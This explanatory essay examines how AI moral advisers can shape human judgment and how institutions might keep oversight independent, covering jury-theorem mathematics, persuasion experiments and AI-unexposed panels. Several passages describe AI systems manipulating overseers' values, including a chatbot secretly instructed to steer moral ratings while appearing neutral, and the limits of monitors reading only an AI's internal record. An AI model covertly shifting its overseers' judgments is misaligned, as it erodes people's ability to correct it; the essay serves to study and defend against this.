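# Keeping human moral judgment independent of AI: unexposed panels, recorded judgments, varied advisers and adversarial review

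## What an independent moral judgment is and what it is worth

In discussions of AI oversight, an independent moral judgment is a judgment about right and wrong that the AI under review did not help to form. Independence comes in degrees, because an AI can influence people's moral views directly, when they use a chatbot, or indirectly, through AI-written text and other people who have adopted its views. All of these count as exposure. Many plans for keeping AI systems in check rely at some point on people who notice when a system's moral advice is wrong, but the system may have shaped part of those people's moral outlook.

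A hypothetical hospital ethics board has nine members and has used an AI adviser for two years. At the start, the members gave great weight to promises doctors had made to patients' families. The adviser's reports gave more weight to expected years of life. The members found the reports careful and well argued, and gradually came to reason the same way. The adviser now recommends breaking such a promise by moving an elderly patient out of intensive care to make room for a younger one, and all nine members approve.

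The vote gives the hospital little reason to think that the recommendation is right. The adviser may have taught the board something true about the value of years of life, or it may have passed on its own mistake. Either way, the members would approve for the same reasons and with the same confidence, and the minutes would look the same.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about automated monitors of AI systems. Suppose a system keeps to its authorized goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave exactly the same internal record. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding monitors of the same record doesn't help, because only information from outside the record can tell the two runs apart. The paper compares this to a bibliography entry, which looks the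 same whether or not the cited work exists. The proof concerns computer programs and applies to an ethics board only by analogy. Unlike the monitor, a board member may remember that she used to see promises differently. Still, a board that reviews its reasoning by its present standards is in much the same position as the monitor, even if it has nine members who all share those standards.

### The problem of corrupted overseers

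Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described the general problem in 2018 and distinguished an accidental form from a deliberate one. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai expected human values to have a similar weakness. In the accidental form, an AI that is trying to help could give people new powers, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could also produce, at a person's request, moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

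In deliberate manipulation, an AI that serves somebody else tries to change a person's values to its owner's advantage. Dai saw an asymmetry between attack and defence. An attacker can easily test whether the manipulation worked by checking whether the target now holds the intended values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest argument, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Cutting off all outside contact would protect a person, but that would have to include contact with other people, who might pass on what an AI told them, and the isolation would badly stunt the person's moral development.

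Some people who discussed the idea with Dai thought the parallel with machine learning was too strong, since people can reason explicitly about a case where their gut reaction fails. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but he doubted that they would do so reliably under heavy pressure, because both can err in the same direction, as they do in motivated reasoning.

The problem bears on corrigibility, a property many safety researchers want AI systems to have, which means roughly that a system stays open to correction by its overseers. This openness protects less if the overseers' values have been going wrong, and Dai argued that corrigibility and safety could even diverge. One reply was that it remains open who should do the correcting, and that a designer could prefer an idealized version of people, or people living in a safe environment, to people as they are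 in the real world.

Institutions can attempt something like this with four ordinary safeguards. An AI-unexposed panel is a group of people who avoid AI advice, so that an institution can compare their judgments with those of people who use it. A recorded judgment is a verdict, with reasons, that a person writes down and finalizes before consulting the AI. An institution can also keep such judgments in a sealed record for years as a standard of comparison. Varied advisers are AI systems from different developers, which an institution consults side by side in the hope that they will not all make the same mistakes. In adversarial review, an institution assigns people to find the strongest case against a recommendation.

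### Causal, statistical and epistemic independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and a safeguard may secure one kind of independence without the others. Two judgments are causally independent when neither influenced the other and nothing influenced both except the matter being judged. They are statistically independent, in the sense used here, when their errors are uncorrelated, so that one judge's mistake does not make the other more likely to make the same mistake. A second judgment is epistemically independent of a first when it gives additional evidence to someone who already knows the first.

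The hospital wants its board's judgment to be epistemically independent of the adviser's, because it already has the adviser's recommendation and needs to know how much the board's approval adds. In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between disagreeing experts, Goldman (2001) works out when a second opinion adds anything. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers gives an outsider no further reason to believe what the guru teaches.

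The proof uses Bayes' rule. Let R stand for "the recommendation is right", A for "the adviser makes it" and B for "the board approves it". Somebody who learns both A and B should multiply the prior odds of R by

P(A | R) / P(A | not R) × P(B | A and R) / P(B | A and not R)

The left-hand fraction measures the evidence from the recommendation alone, and the right-hand fraction measures what the board adds. A blind follower approves with probability 1 whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the approval doesn't change the odds set by the recommendation. Goldman shows that someone who goes along with the adviser 80% of the time, or 40% of the time, also adds nothing if the percentage is the same for right and wrong recommendations. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

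Suppose that before the hospital's board meets, the adviser's track record gives a recommendation an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1 (the numbers are invented).

| Board | Approves right recommendations | Approves wrong recommendations | Chance of being right after approval | Chance of being right after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discriminating | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Partly shaped by the adviser | 90% | 60% | 86% | 50% |
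| Independent | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |

The middle row is probably the realistic one. In it, approval by a partly shaped board multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while rejection divides them by 4. When an adviser's influence mainly pushes a board towards saying yes, the board's approval loses most of its value as evidence, but its rejection keeps a good deal. A hospital should therefore take such a board's objections seriously even if it learns little from the board's approval.

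Goldman describes two ways a second judge can add evidence. The judge can reach the conclusion without relying on the first judge, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event from different windows. Or the judge can listen to the first judge's reasons, think of objections the first judge never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Epistemic independence therefore does not require causal independence, and a board that has read the adviser's report can still check it. In moral cases, however, members test the report against their own standards, which two years of reports may have altered. If they no longer think promises weigh much, for example, they will not think of an objection about broken promises.

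In *When experts disagree*, Coady calls the claim that dependent opinions add nothing the "non-independence principle", and argues that it is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples that make it look plausible are unconvincing. The algebra above does hold for anyone who is equally likely to follow right and wrong recommendations, but how often real followers fit that description is an open question. People usually choose whom to follow, and some choose well. If the hospital board picked its adviser after testing several on cases that the members had already thought through, its choice is evidence in the adviser's favour. The board's later approvals do not add to that evidence.

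### Common causes and large groups

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) work out how causal and statistical independence are connected. They start from a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they share a common cause, and the correlation disappears once all their common causes are held fixed. Jurors usually agree more than chance would predict because the defendant's guilt or innocence leaves evidence that reaches them all, and this kind of agreement is welcome. But if sunny weather makes jurors lenient, even someone who knows that the defendant is innocent can learn something about one juror's vote from another's, because a vote to acquit makes it more likely that the day was sunny.

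Dietrich and Spiekermann separate four conditions of independence by what is held fixed: nothing, the truth, the common causes of the opinions, or both the truth and the common causes. Classical arguments for the wisdom of crowds assume independence with only the truth held fixed. That assumption is safe if the truth is the only thing that influences more than one judge, which they consider a rather special case. Independence is much easier to defend when both the truth and the common causes are held fixed. It then requires that no judge's opinion influence another's. It also requires, roughly, that the judges' opinions and the influences particular to each judge do not jointly bring about the fact being judged.

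An AI adviser that every board member reads is a common cause of their judgments. If the hospital interviewed the nine members separately and forbade them to talk to each other, it would remove their influence on one another but not the adviser's influence on all of them. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example. In late 2007, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from communicating. They may still be wrong together, since they read the same misleading evidence about the banks and interpret it with the same theory.

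Dietrich and Spiekermann's paper also revises the best-known mathematical argument for trusting large groups, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the members' judgments are independent given the truth, then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With members who are right only 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 100,000 would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, because no electorate is close to infallible.

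In their replacement, problems differ in difficulty. A problem is easy if its circumstances, including the evidence and all other common causes, make each member more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if they make each member more likely to be wrong than right. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right about the easy problems and wrong about the difficult ones, so its overall accuracy approaches the share of easy problems. If 80% of the problems are easy and the rest are difficult, accuracy approaches 80%.

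Under unfavourable conditions, enlarging a group makes its majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half the problems are easy and members answer them correctly 99% of the time, while the other half are difficult and members answer them correctly 49% of the time. A single member is right in 74% of all cases. The majority of a very large group is right in only about 50%, because it gets almost all the easy problems right and almost all the difficult ones wrong. Similarly, if the hospital's adviser has misled its readers about a class of cases so badly that most of them would get such a case wrong, adding more of those readers to the board makes the majority more likely to be wrong about that class.

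People who have never used a language model may still share its prejudices, because developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, including the books and newspapers those people grew up with. An unexposed panel that agrees with an AI could therefore be sharing an old human mistake with it. Such a panel offers protection against errors that the AI spread among its users, but not against errors that both learned from the same writing.

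### How many judges a group is worth

For judgments that people express as numbers, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how acceptable an action is, one can calculate what a shared influence costs. Suppose that n judges rate an action, that each judge's error has the same variance σ², and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that their errors have no tendency to go together, and 1 that they go together completely.) The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average error:

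σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For k judges with uncorrelated errors the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
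| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

One hundred judges thus count as about 17 independent judges at a correlation of 0.05 and as about 3 at a correlation of 0.3. When the correlation ρ is above zero, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges are added. At 0.3, the first ten judges count as 2.7 and the next ninety add roughly half a judge. An institution with ten such reviewers would gain far more by lowering the correlation to 0.05 than by hiring any number of new reviewers who err the way the present ones do. The same arithmetic applies to groups of AI advisers, and researchers have begun to measure the correlations among them.

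The formula assumes equal correlations, but it remains exact for a simple average when some pairs of judges are more alike than others, as long as ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. The assumption of equal variances matters more, because if some judges are much more accurate than others, an institution should give them more weight instead of counting all judges equally. The formula also does not apply directly to majority votes on yes-or-no questions, because the pairwise correlation alone does not determine the probability that the majority is right. The jury theorem with easy and difficult problems is the better guide for those votes.

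So far the errors average out to zero over many cases. Suppose instead that every judge's ratings are off by the same amount b on average, perhaps because all of them learned from the same adviser. The mean squared error of the group's average rating is then

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The number of judges appears only in the second term. Suppose the shared bias b is 5 points on the scale, the standard deviation σ is 10 points and the correlation ρ is 0.05. A single judge then has a mean squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. The error falls to 39.5 with ten judges and to about 31 with a hundred, but no group, however large, gets below 30. The shared bias contributes 25 of that 30, which would remain even if ρ were zero, and the correlation contributes the other 5.

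The same AI can cause both correlated errors and a shared bias, so the two are easy to confuse. If its influence raises the judges' ratings together on some cases and lowers them together on others, it increases the correlation, ρ. If it pushes their ratings the same way on every case, it changes the shared bias, b, but not ρ, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their average, whatever that average is. Vigorous disagreement among board members is therefore some evidence against a high correlation but none against a shared bias, since their ratings could range from 40 to 90 and still all be 5 points too high.

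Nobody can find b by studying the board alone. The board's ratings have to be compared with something outside, such as the ratings of people who never used the adviser, and that comparison gives only the difference between two biases. If the unexposed raters are 2 points too high and the board is 5 points too high, the hospital sees a gap of 3 points.

### Error without an agreed answer

These results assume that one of the alternatives is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe in *Jury Theorems* as the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. In *Independent Opinions?* they expressly exclude views on which the opinions of the people concerned determine which opinion is correct. They compare this to a bank run, which people can cause by predicting it. If morality worked this way, an AI that changed everybody's moral opinions would also change the right answers,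 so it could never lead a whole society into error.

Some philosophers hold a more complex view in this family, which works better. They say the right answer is the one people would reach after careful reflection under good conditions. What people think now does not settle that answer, so they can still all be wrong at once, and the formulas can still apply. The proposal to let an AI take corrections from people in a safe environment clearly resembles this view.

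Someone who denies moral truth can instead define "error" as the difference between what a person judges now and what the same person would have judged without the AI. The algebra stays the same. The bias b becomes the average shift the AI has caused in the group, σ² becomes the variance of the individual shifts, and ρ becomes the correlation between them. If a board's ratings have all moved 5 points towards its adviser's view, then b is 5, whatever the truth about the patients.

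Under this second meaning, any shift counts as error, even if the AI talked somebody out of a prejudice, so the number measures the AI's influence but not whether that influence was an improvement. The number also depends on what "without the AI" means. The board members would have spent the two years reading and talking to somebody, and a persuasive chairman might have moved them just as far. An institution that uses this measure has to specify the alternative, for instance the same work with the same documents and no AI adviser.

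Believers in moral truth will often need the second meaning too, because they have no known right answers to check judgments against. In medicine, a researcher can compare diagnoses with later biopsies and calculate how two doctors' errors correlate. For most moral questions, a researcher can observe only that two people agree. Competent judges agree partly because they are right, so agreement alone does not show how much of it comes from a shared adviser. Influence is easier to measure. If researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI and others to work without it, the difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates b in the second sense, without anyone having to settle what the right rating was. The individual shifts, and with them σ² and ρ, are harder to estimate, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the AI at the same moment. A judgment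 that the person recorded beforehand is the closest substitute, though people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI.

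## How far talking with AI moves moral judgments

Since ChatGPT's first weeks, researchers have been comparing people who received different moral advice from AI. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers supported or opposed the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. A week later, they showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path.

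The advice moved people in both versions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up, reports that in the bridge version, 63% of those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for it, compared with 25% after reading an argument against it. The effect was about as large when the researchers attributed the same text to a human moral adviser. Although 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, the judgments they thought they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

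Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Attentive readers may be easier to influence than people who skim, so the effect on all 1,851 participants was probably smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the gap of 38 percentage points combines the effects of opposing advice.

### Whether people respond to the reasons

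*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts because few people ever face a choice about sacrificing a stranger. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly on a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. Participants considered a human philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but still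 moved towards the AI advice.

Giving useless advice earlier did not weaken the chatbot's influence either. In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to be either helpful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants to one person who asked about lazy teammates. People who had talked to this version rated it far lower, but its later advice on a moral question moved them about as much as it moved the other participants.

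In the third experiment, which varied the reasons given for the advice, Landes and colleagues had 663 people judge a case, read a recommendation to take the selfish option, and judge again. People given good reasons or no reasons became about 8 points more selfish overall, with no significant difference between the two groups. People given absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, became 7 points less selfish. The researchers conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. The follow-up to the trolley study is consistent with this, since 70% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it with an argument and 77% when it recommended it without one.

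These results affect how much evidence a user's agreement provides. Someone who rejects only absurd advice will follow plausible mistakes as readily as plausible truths, and is therefore close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, whose agreement adds no evidence. A hospital's adviser is unlikely to make absurd mistakes. But most of these participants spent a few minutes on a stranger's laptop, and members of an ethics board deciding a real patient's case may read more critically.

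*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, reports a different result about reasons. It adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which many people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give them. The 165 participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had spoken. In two other groups, a hidden assistant played recordings of a robotic voice, presented as an AI. The voice gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of ethical justification. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what the researchers took to be the accepted moral view.

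The conformity score was the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of predicted answers, so a lower score means more conformity. It was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that did not. Participants conformed much more to the AI when it gave reasons. The difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority was not statistically significant, but with about 41 people per group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

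Venerina and colleagues also had participants write down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the reasoning AI and 0.8% for the bare AI. The actors who formed the human majority made people say things they did not believe, while people who followed the reasoning AI usually wrote down the answer they had given aloud. If that holds for real boards, a secret ballot would remove much of the pressure members put on each other but little of an AI adviser's influence.

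However, the paper is seriously ambiguous about which answers the AI was scripted to give. It describes them as favouring moral rules, but the sample justifications and the interviews show the AI favouring saving more lives. It also derives the predicted answers from the control group, and closeness to them counts as conformity only if the researchers wrote the script by reversing the control group's answers. The comparison between reasons and no reasons is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

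If the result is sound, it may still be compatible with the British one. Several people who heard the bare answers told interviewers that the AI must be badly trained. A verdict that offends common morality might need a justification to seem good enough, while advice to take an extra $100 for a laptop does not. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

### Arguing people out of a judgment they have already made

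In most of these experiments, people saw the advice before they gave any answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) instead had participants in Japan judge the switch and bridge dilemmas first, on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The participants were 56 younger adults (aged 19 to 28) and 74 older adults (aged 65 to 83). An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read the case aloud and then answered again. On the second answer, 32% moved to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37% did so in the bridge dilemma.

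Older adults reversed their judgments somewhat more often than younger adults (39% against 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% against 32% in the bridge dilemma), though the overall difference was just short of statistical significance. Only 12% of the older adults had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger group, so the effects of age and unfamiliarity are hard to separate. People who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to change their minds, as were those in the switch dilemma who had low confidence in their first answer. General trust in AI did not predict who would change their mind.

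The experiment in Japan had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, and no group that read one from a person. A step from 3 to 4 on the scale counted as a reversal, and some people close to the middle would probably have taken that step anyway. The third of participants who reversed their judgments is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the arguments' effect. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg offers some reassurance, since it found that initial moral decisions became substantially less stable when advice opposed them, and that AI and human advice had comparable effects.

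### Effects that last two weeks

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who change their moral judgments after talking with a chatbot later change them back. In the first of three waves, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with GPT-4o and judged each one again after discussing it. They were randomly assigned to a version instructed to argue deontologically, from moral rules and duties, or one instructed to argue as a utilitarian, from the consequences for everyone's welfare. Each participant exchanged about 49 messages with the model on average, between two and three per dilemma. Two weeks after the discussions, everyone judged the dilemmas alone once more.

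A person who approves of killing one to save five may care a great deal about consequences or may just have little objection to killing. A simple count of answers can't distinguish these attitudes, so the researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, which separates them by using two kinds of dilemma. In ten incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so it is acceptable under only one of the two moral theories. In ten congruent dilemmas, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so it is unacceptable under both.

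Let U be the probability that concern for consequences settles a person's answer, and D the probability that aversion to doing harm settles it when concern for consequences does not. Then

rejections in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U)D

rejections in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. Someone who rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 4 of 10 incongruent ones has U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. Someone who rejects it in 5 of 10 and 4 of 10 has U = 0.1 and D = 0.44. Both approve of the same number of sacrifices for the greater good, but the second person cares less about consequences and less about harm. (If U equals 1, the division is impossible, and Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant for this reason.)

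The table shows the average scores on a standardized scale.

| Model and inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model: deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

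Each model raised the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. If scores are normally distributed, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group when d is 0.90, and above about 70% when d is 0.53.

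About 72% of the rise in deontological inclination and 81% of the rise in utilitarian inclination remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian influence lasts longer, because only the deontological scores fell significantly between the second and third waves. But deontological scores fell by 0.23 and utilitarian scores by 0.16, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion in a sample of this size.

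The study had no group that worked without a model, but this matters little for the differences between the two groups, since both took the same tests at the same times. The reuse of the dilemmas is a bigger weakness. Participants had argued through all 20 cases with a chatbot, and some may have remembered their verdicts two weeks later, so the third wave's results are not enough to show that their moral outlook had changed.

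A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly addresses both weaknesses. Compared with a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model, people who talked to the deontological model scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and, unlike in the first experiment, lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67). Afterwards, all participants rated 11 policies they had not discussed with a model, including abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation, firearm restrictions and the death penalty.

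Here the researchers used mediation analysis, which multiplies the model's effect on people's moral inclination by the association between that inclination and support for a policy. By this estimate, the deontological model's effect on deontological inclination lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered the intention to vote for all 11. The utilitarian model had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy. Because the policies range from politically left to right, Lyu and colleagues interpret the result as reflecting a reluctance to endorse change that might violate a moral value.

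The experiment randomized only the conversations, so the link between inclinations and policy views is a correlation, which some third trait may explain. If the link is causal, an AI adviser could influence verdicts on questions it had never discussed, which would be worrying for oversight. Participants rated the policies right after the dilemmas, so the experiment can't show whether any effect on these views would have lasted even two weeks.

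### Regression to the mean in a smaller study

The design of the other experiment with a follow-up makes its lasting effect harder to interpret. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, under instructions to appear neutral and never reveal its aim. In the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

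The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 26 people it steered in both directions, lenient steering moved the average rating from 7.49 to 7.10 right after the conversation and 6.97 two weeks later. Strict steering moved it from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings in the control rounds barely changed, at 5.40, 5.40 and 5.37. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

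Regression to the mean could also produce this result. A rating of 8 partly reflects a real opinion and partly a passing mood. The mood will usually be different next time, so unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise, even without persuasion. The chatbot always pushed in those directions. The flat average in the control rounds does not rule this out, because those rounds mixed high and low first ratings, whose movements would cancel out.

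Teng and colleagues answered this objection by splitting the control rounds at the midpoint and comparing high ratings with high and low with low. Neither the high nor the low control ratings changed significantly over a five-minute conversation, while the steered ratings did. This is good evidence for an immediate effect, but the control conversations were not about the act. Any discussion of it, even an impartial one, might have made people think again instead of repeating the number they had just given.

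The results after two weeks are less clear. The steered ratings stayed about where they were after the conversation, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the high control ratings had also fallen significantly by then, so the controls were catching up. The researchers do not report the comparison that would settle this, which is the full change from the first rating to the last in steered rounds and in control rounds that started equally high or low. Their suggestion that the effect grew over the two weeks has the same problem, and the change between the second and third ratings was not significant.

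The evidence that these changes last therefore comes mainly from Lyu and colleagues, who chose the direction of the argument at random rather than basing it on the participant's first answer. They also found that similar people moved towards rules or towards consequences depending on which model they talked to, so a change of mind after such a conversation is not by itself evidence of moral progress.

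### Ordinary use over months

The chatbots in the two follow-up studies had instructions to argue for one side, and the AI in the Moscow experiment read from a script. Ordinary users ask for help with a letter or a quarrel and get moral views in passing, from a system that nobody has told to persuade them. The original trolley study came closest to ordinary use because it took ChatGPT's answers to plain questions, though the researchers picked equal numbers for and against the sacrifice. Advice split evenly like this changes individual opinions but leaves a large group's average roughly unchanged.

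An adviser that consistently leans to one side would move everyone's judgments in the same direction, creating a shared bias. Ordinary chatbots can have such a lean. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The hospital's adviser, which favors expected years of life, could shift people's judgments without being instructed to persuade anyone, just by giving the same kind of advice for two years.

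None of the moral experiments described here followed people for more than two weeks after they talked to the AI. The best hint of a longer effect comes from an experiment on a different subject, cited by Landes and colleagues, in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. That reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute. After a change in moral view, people might return to their earlier view more easily, or less easily because no fact will contradict the new one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, also leaves to longer studies the question of whether people who receive repeated advice gradually adopt the adviser's moral orientation.

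Repetition could matter more than the strength of any single conversation. Suppose every two weeks of use shifts a person's views by the same amount s, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift remains two weeks later. The total shift then levels off at s/(1 − r). In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained, which would give limits of about 3.6 and 5.3 times s. A small effect every two weeks could therefore become considerable within a few months.

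The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation moves a person as much as the first and that each shift keeps fading at the same rate. People may get used to an adviser's arguments or choose a chatbot that already agrees with them, which would keep the total well below these limits. The total could also exceed the limits if part of each shift is permanent or if newer models are more persuasive than GPT-4o.

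## Panels kept away from AI advice

To set up a panel unexposed to AI, an institution recruits people who have little contact with AI and agrees with them on how strictly they will avoid it. The institution gives them written cases, collects their judgments in private, and compares these with the judgments of staff who use an AI adviser. If the two groups differ by more than an amount set in advance, the institution investigates why.

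No institution appears to run a panel on moral questions whose members are kept away from AI advice. The closest examples are the control groups in persuasion experiments, which disband when the experiment ends, and juries and citizens' assemblies, which serve other purposes. Evidence about how such a panel would work therefore comes mostly from opinion polls, online experiments and the courts.

### Recruiting and screening members

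In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot, and 51% said no (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of adults might therefore be eligible for a panel of non-users, but non-users are much older than users. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same survey, puts the share of non-users at 34% among people under 30, 39% among those aged 30 to 49, 58% among those aged 50 to 64, and 77% among those 65 and over.

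A May 2026 Elon University survey suggests a smaller pool. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. The gap between this and Pew's 49% is wider than it looks, because Pew's figure covers anyone who ever uses a chatbot and so should be the larger of the two.

Growth between February and May explains only a little of the difference. Elon's figure for weekly use had been 52% in early 2025, so it rose by roughly one percentage point a month. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points, so Elon's would have to be very large to account for the rest. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, while the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) describes an earlier Elon survey that ran only in English. This difference probably matters little, because Hispanic adults in Pew's survey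 were just as likely to use chatbots as adults in general.

The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. *AI Usage in America* (2026), by SSRS, the polling firm whose panel Elon had used before, contains the same 65% for the same five days in May and appears to draw on the same interviews. SSRS asks about "AI platforms" by name, while Pew asks about "chatbots". Pew and Elon found similar shares of adults using ChatGPT (44% and 43%, respectively) but different shares using Google's Gemini (24% and 38%). Google has built Gemini into its search engine and phones, so some people may use it without thinking of it as a chatbot. In a Morning Consult poll included in the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), one-third of Americans had never used a chatbot, which is closer to Elon's result.

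An interviewer who asks candidates only about chatbots will let in people who use AI in other products. Screening questions should ask about each product separately, including software used at work, and should cover past and present use. They should also cover search engines. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Since 51% do not use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries but do not use chatbots, which is more than a fifth of all non-users.

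### Setting the grade of separation

The strictest rule bars panel members from using chatbots for anything while they serve. This keeps them from picking up a chatbot's moral views in passing, for example when asking for help with a difficult email to a relative. Members are still exposed to AI-written text and to friends who use AI, which limits how long the panel stays useful.

A looser rule lets members use AI for anything except the cases before them and the moral questions those cases raise. Courts treat most jurors this way, letting them go home and read anything that isn't about the trial. Many more people could accept such a rule. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of US adults were asking chatbots about that year's elections, although about half of adults use chatbots. But the boundary is harder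 to draw around a moral question than around an election. A member who asks a chatbot whether she must keep a promise to her mother may not notice that she has consulted it about the hospital's case. The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues also suggests that a chatbot's arguments can affect views on policies it never discussed. If so, a ban on particular subjects would not prevent that influence.

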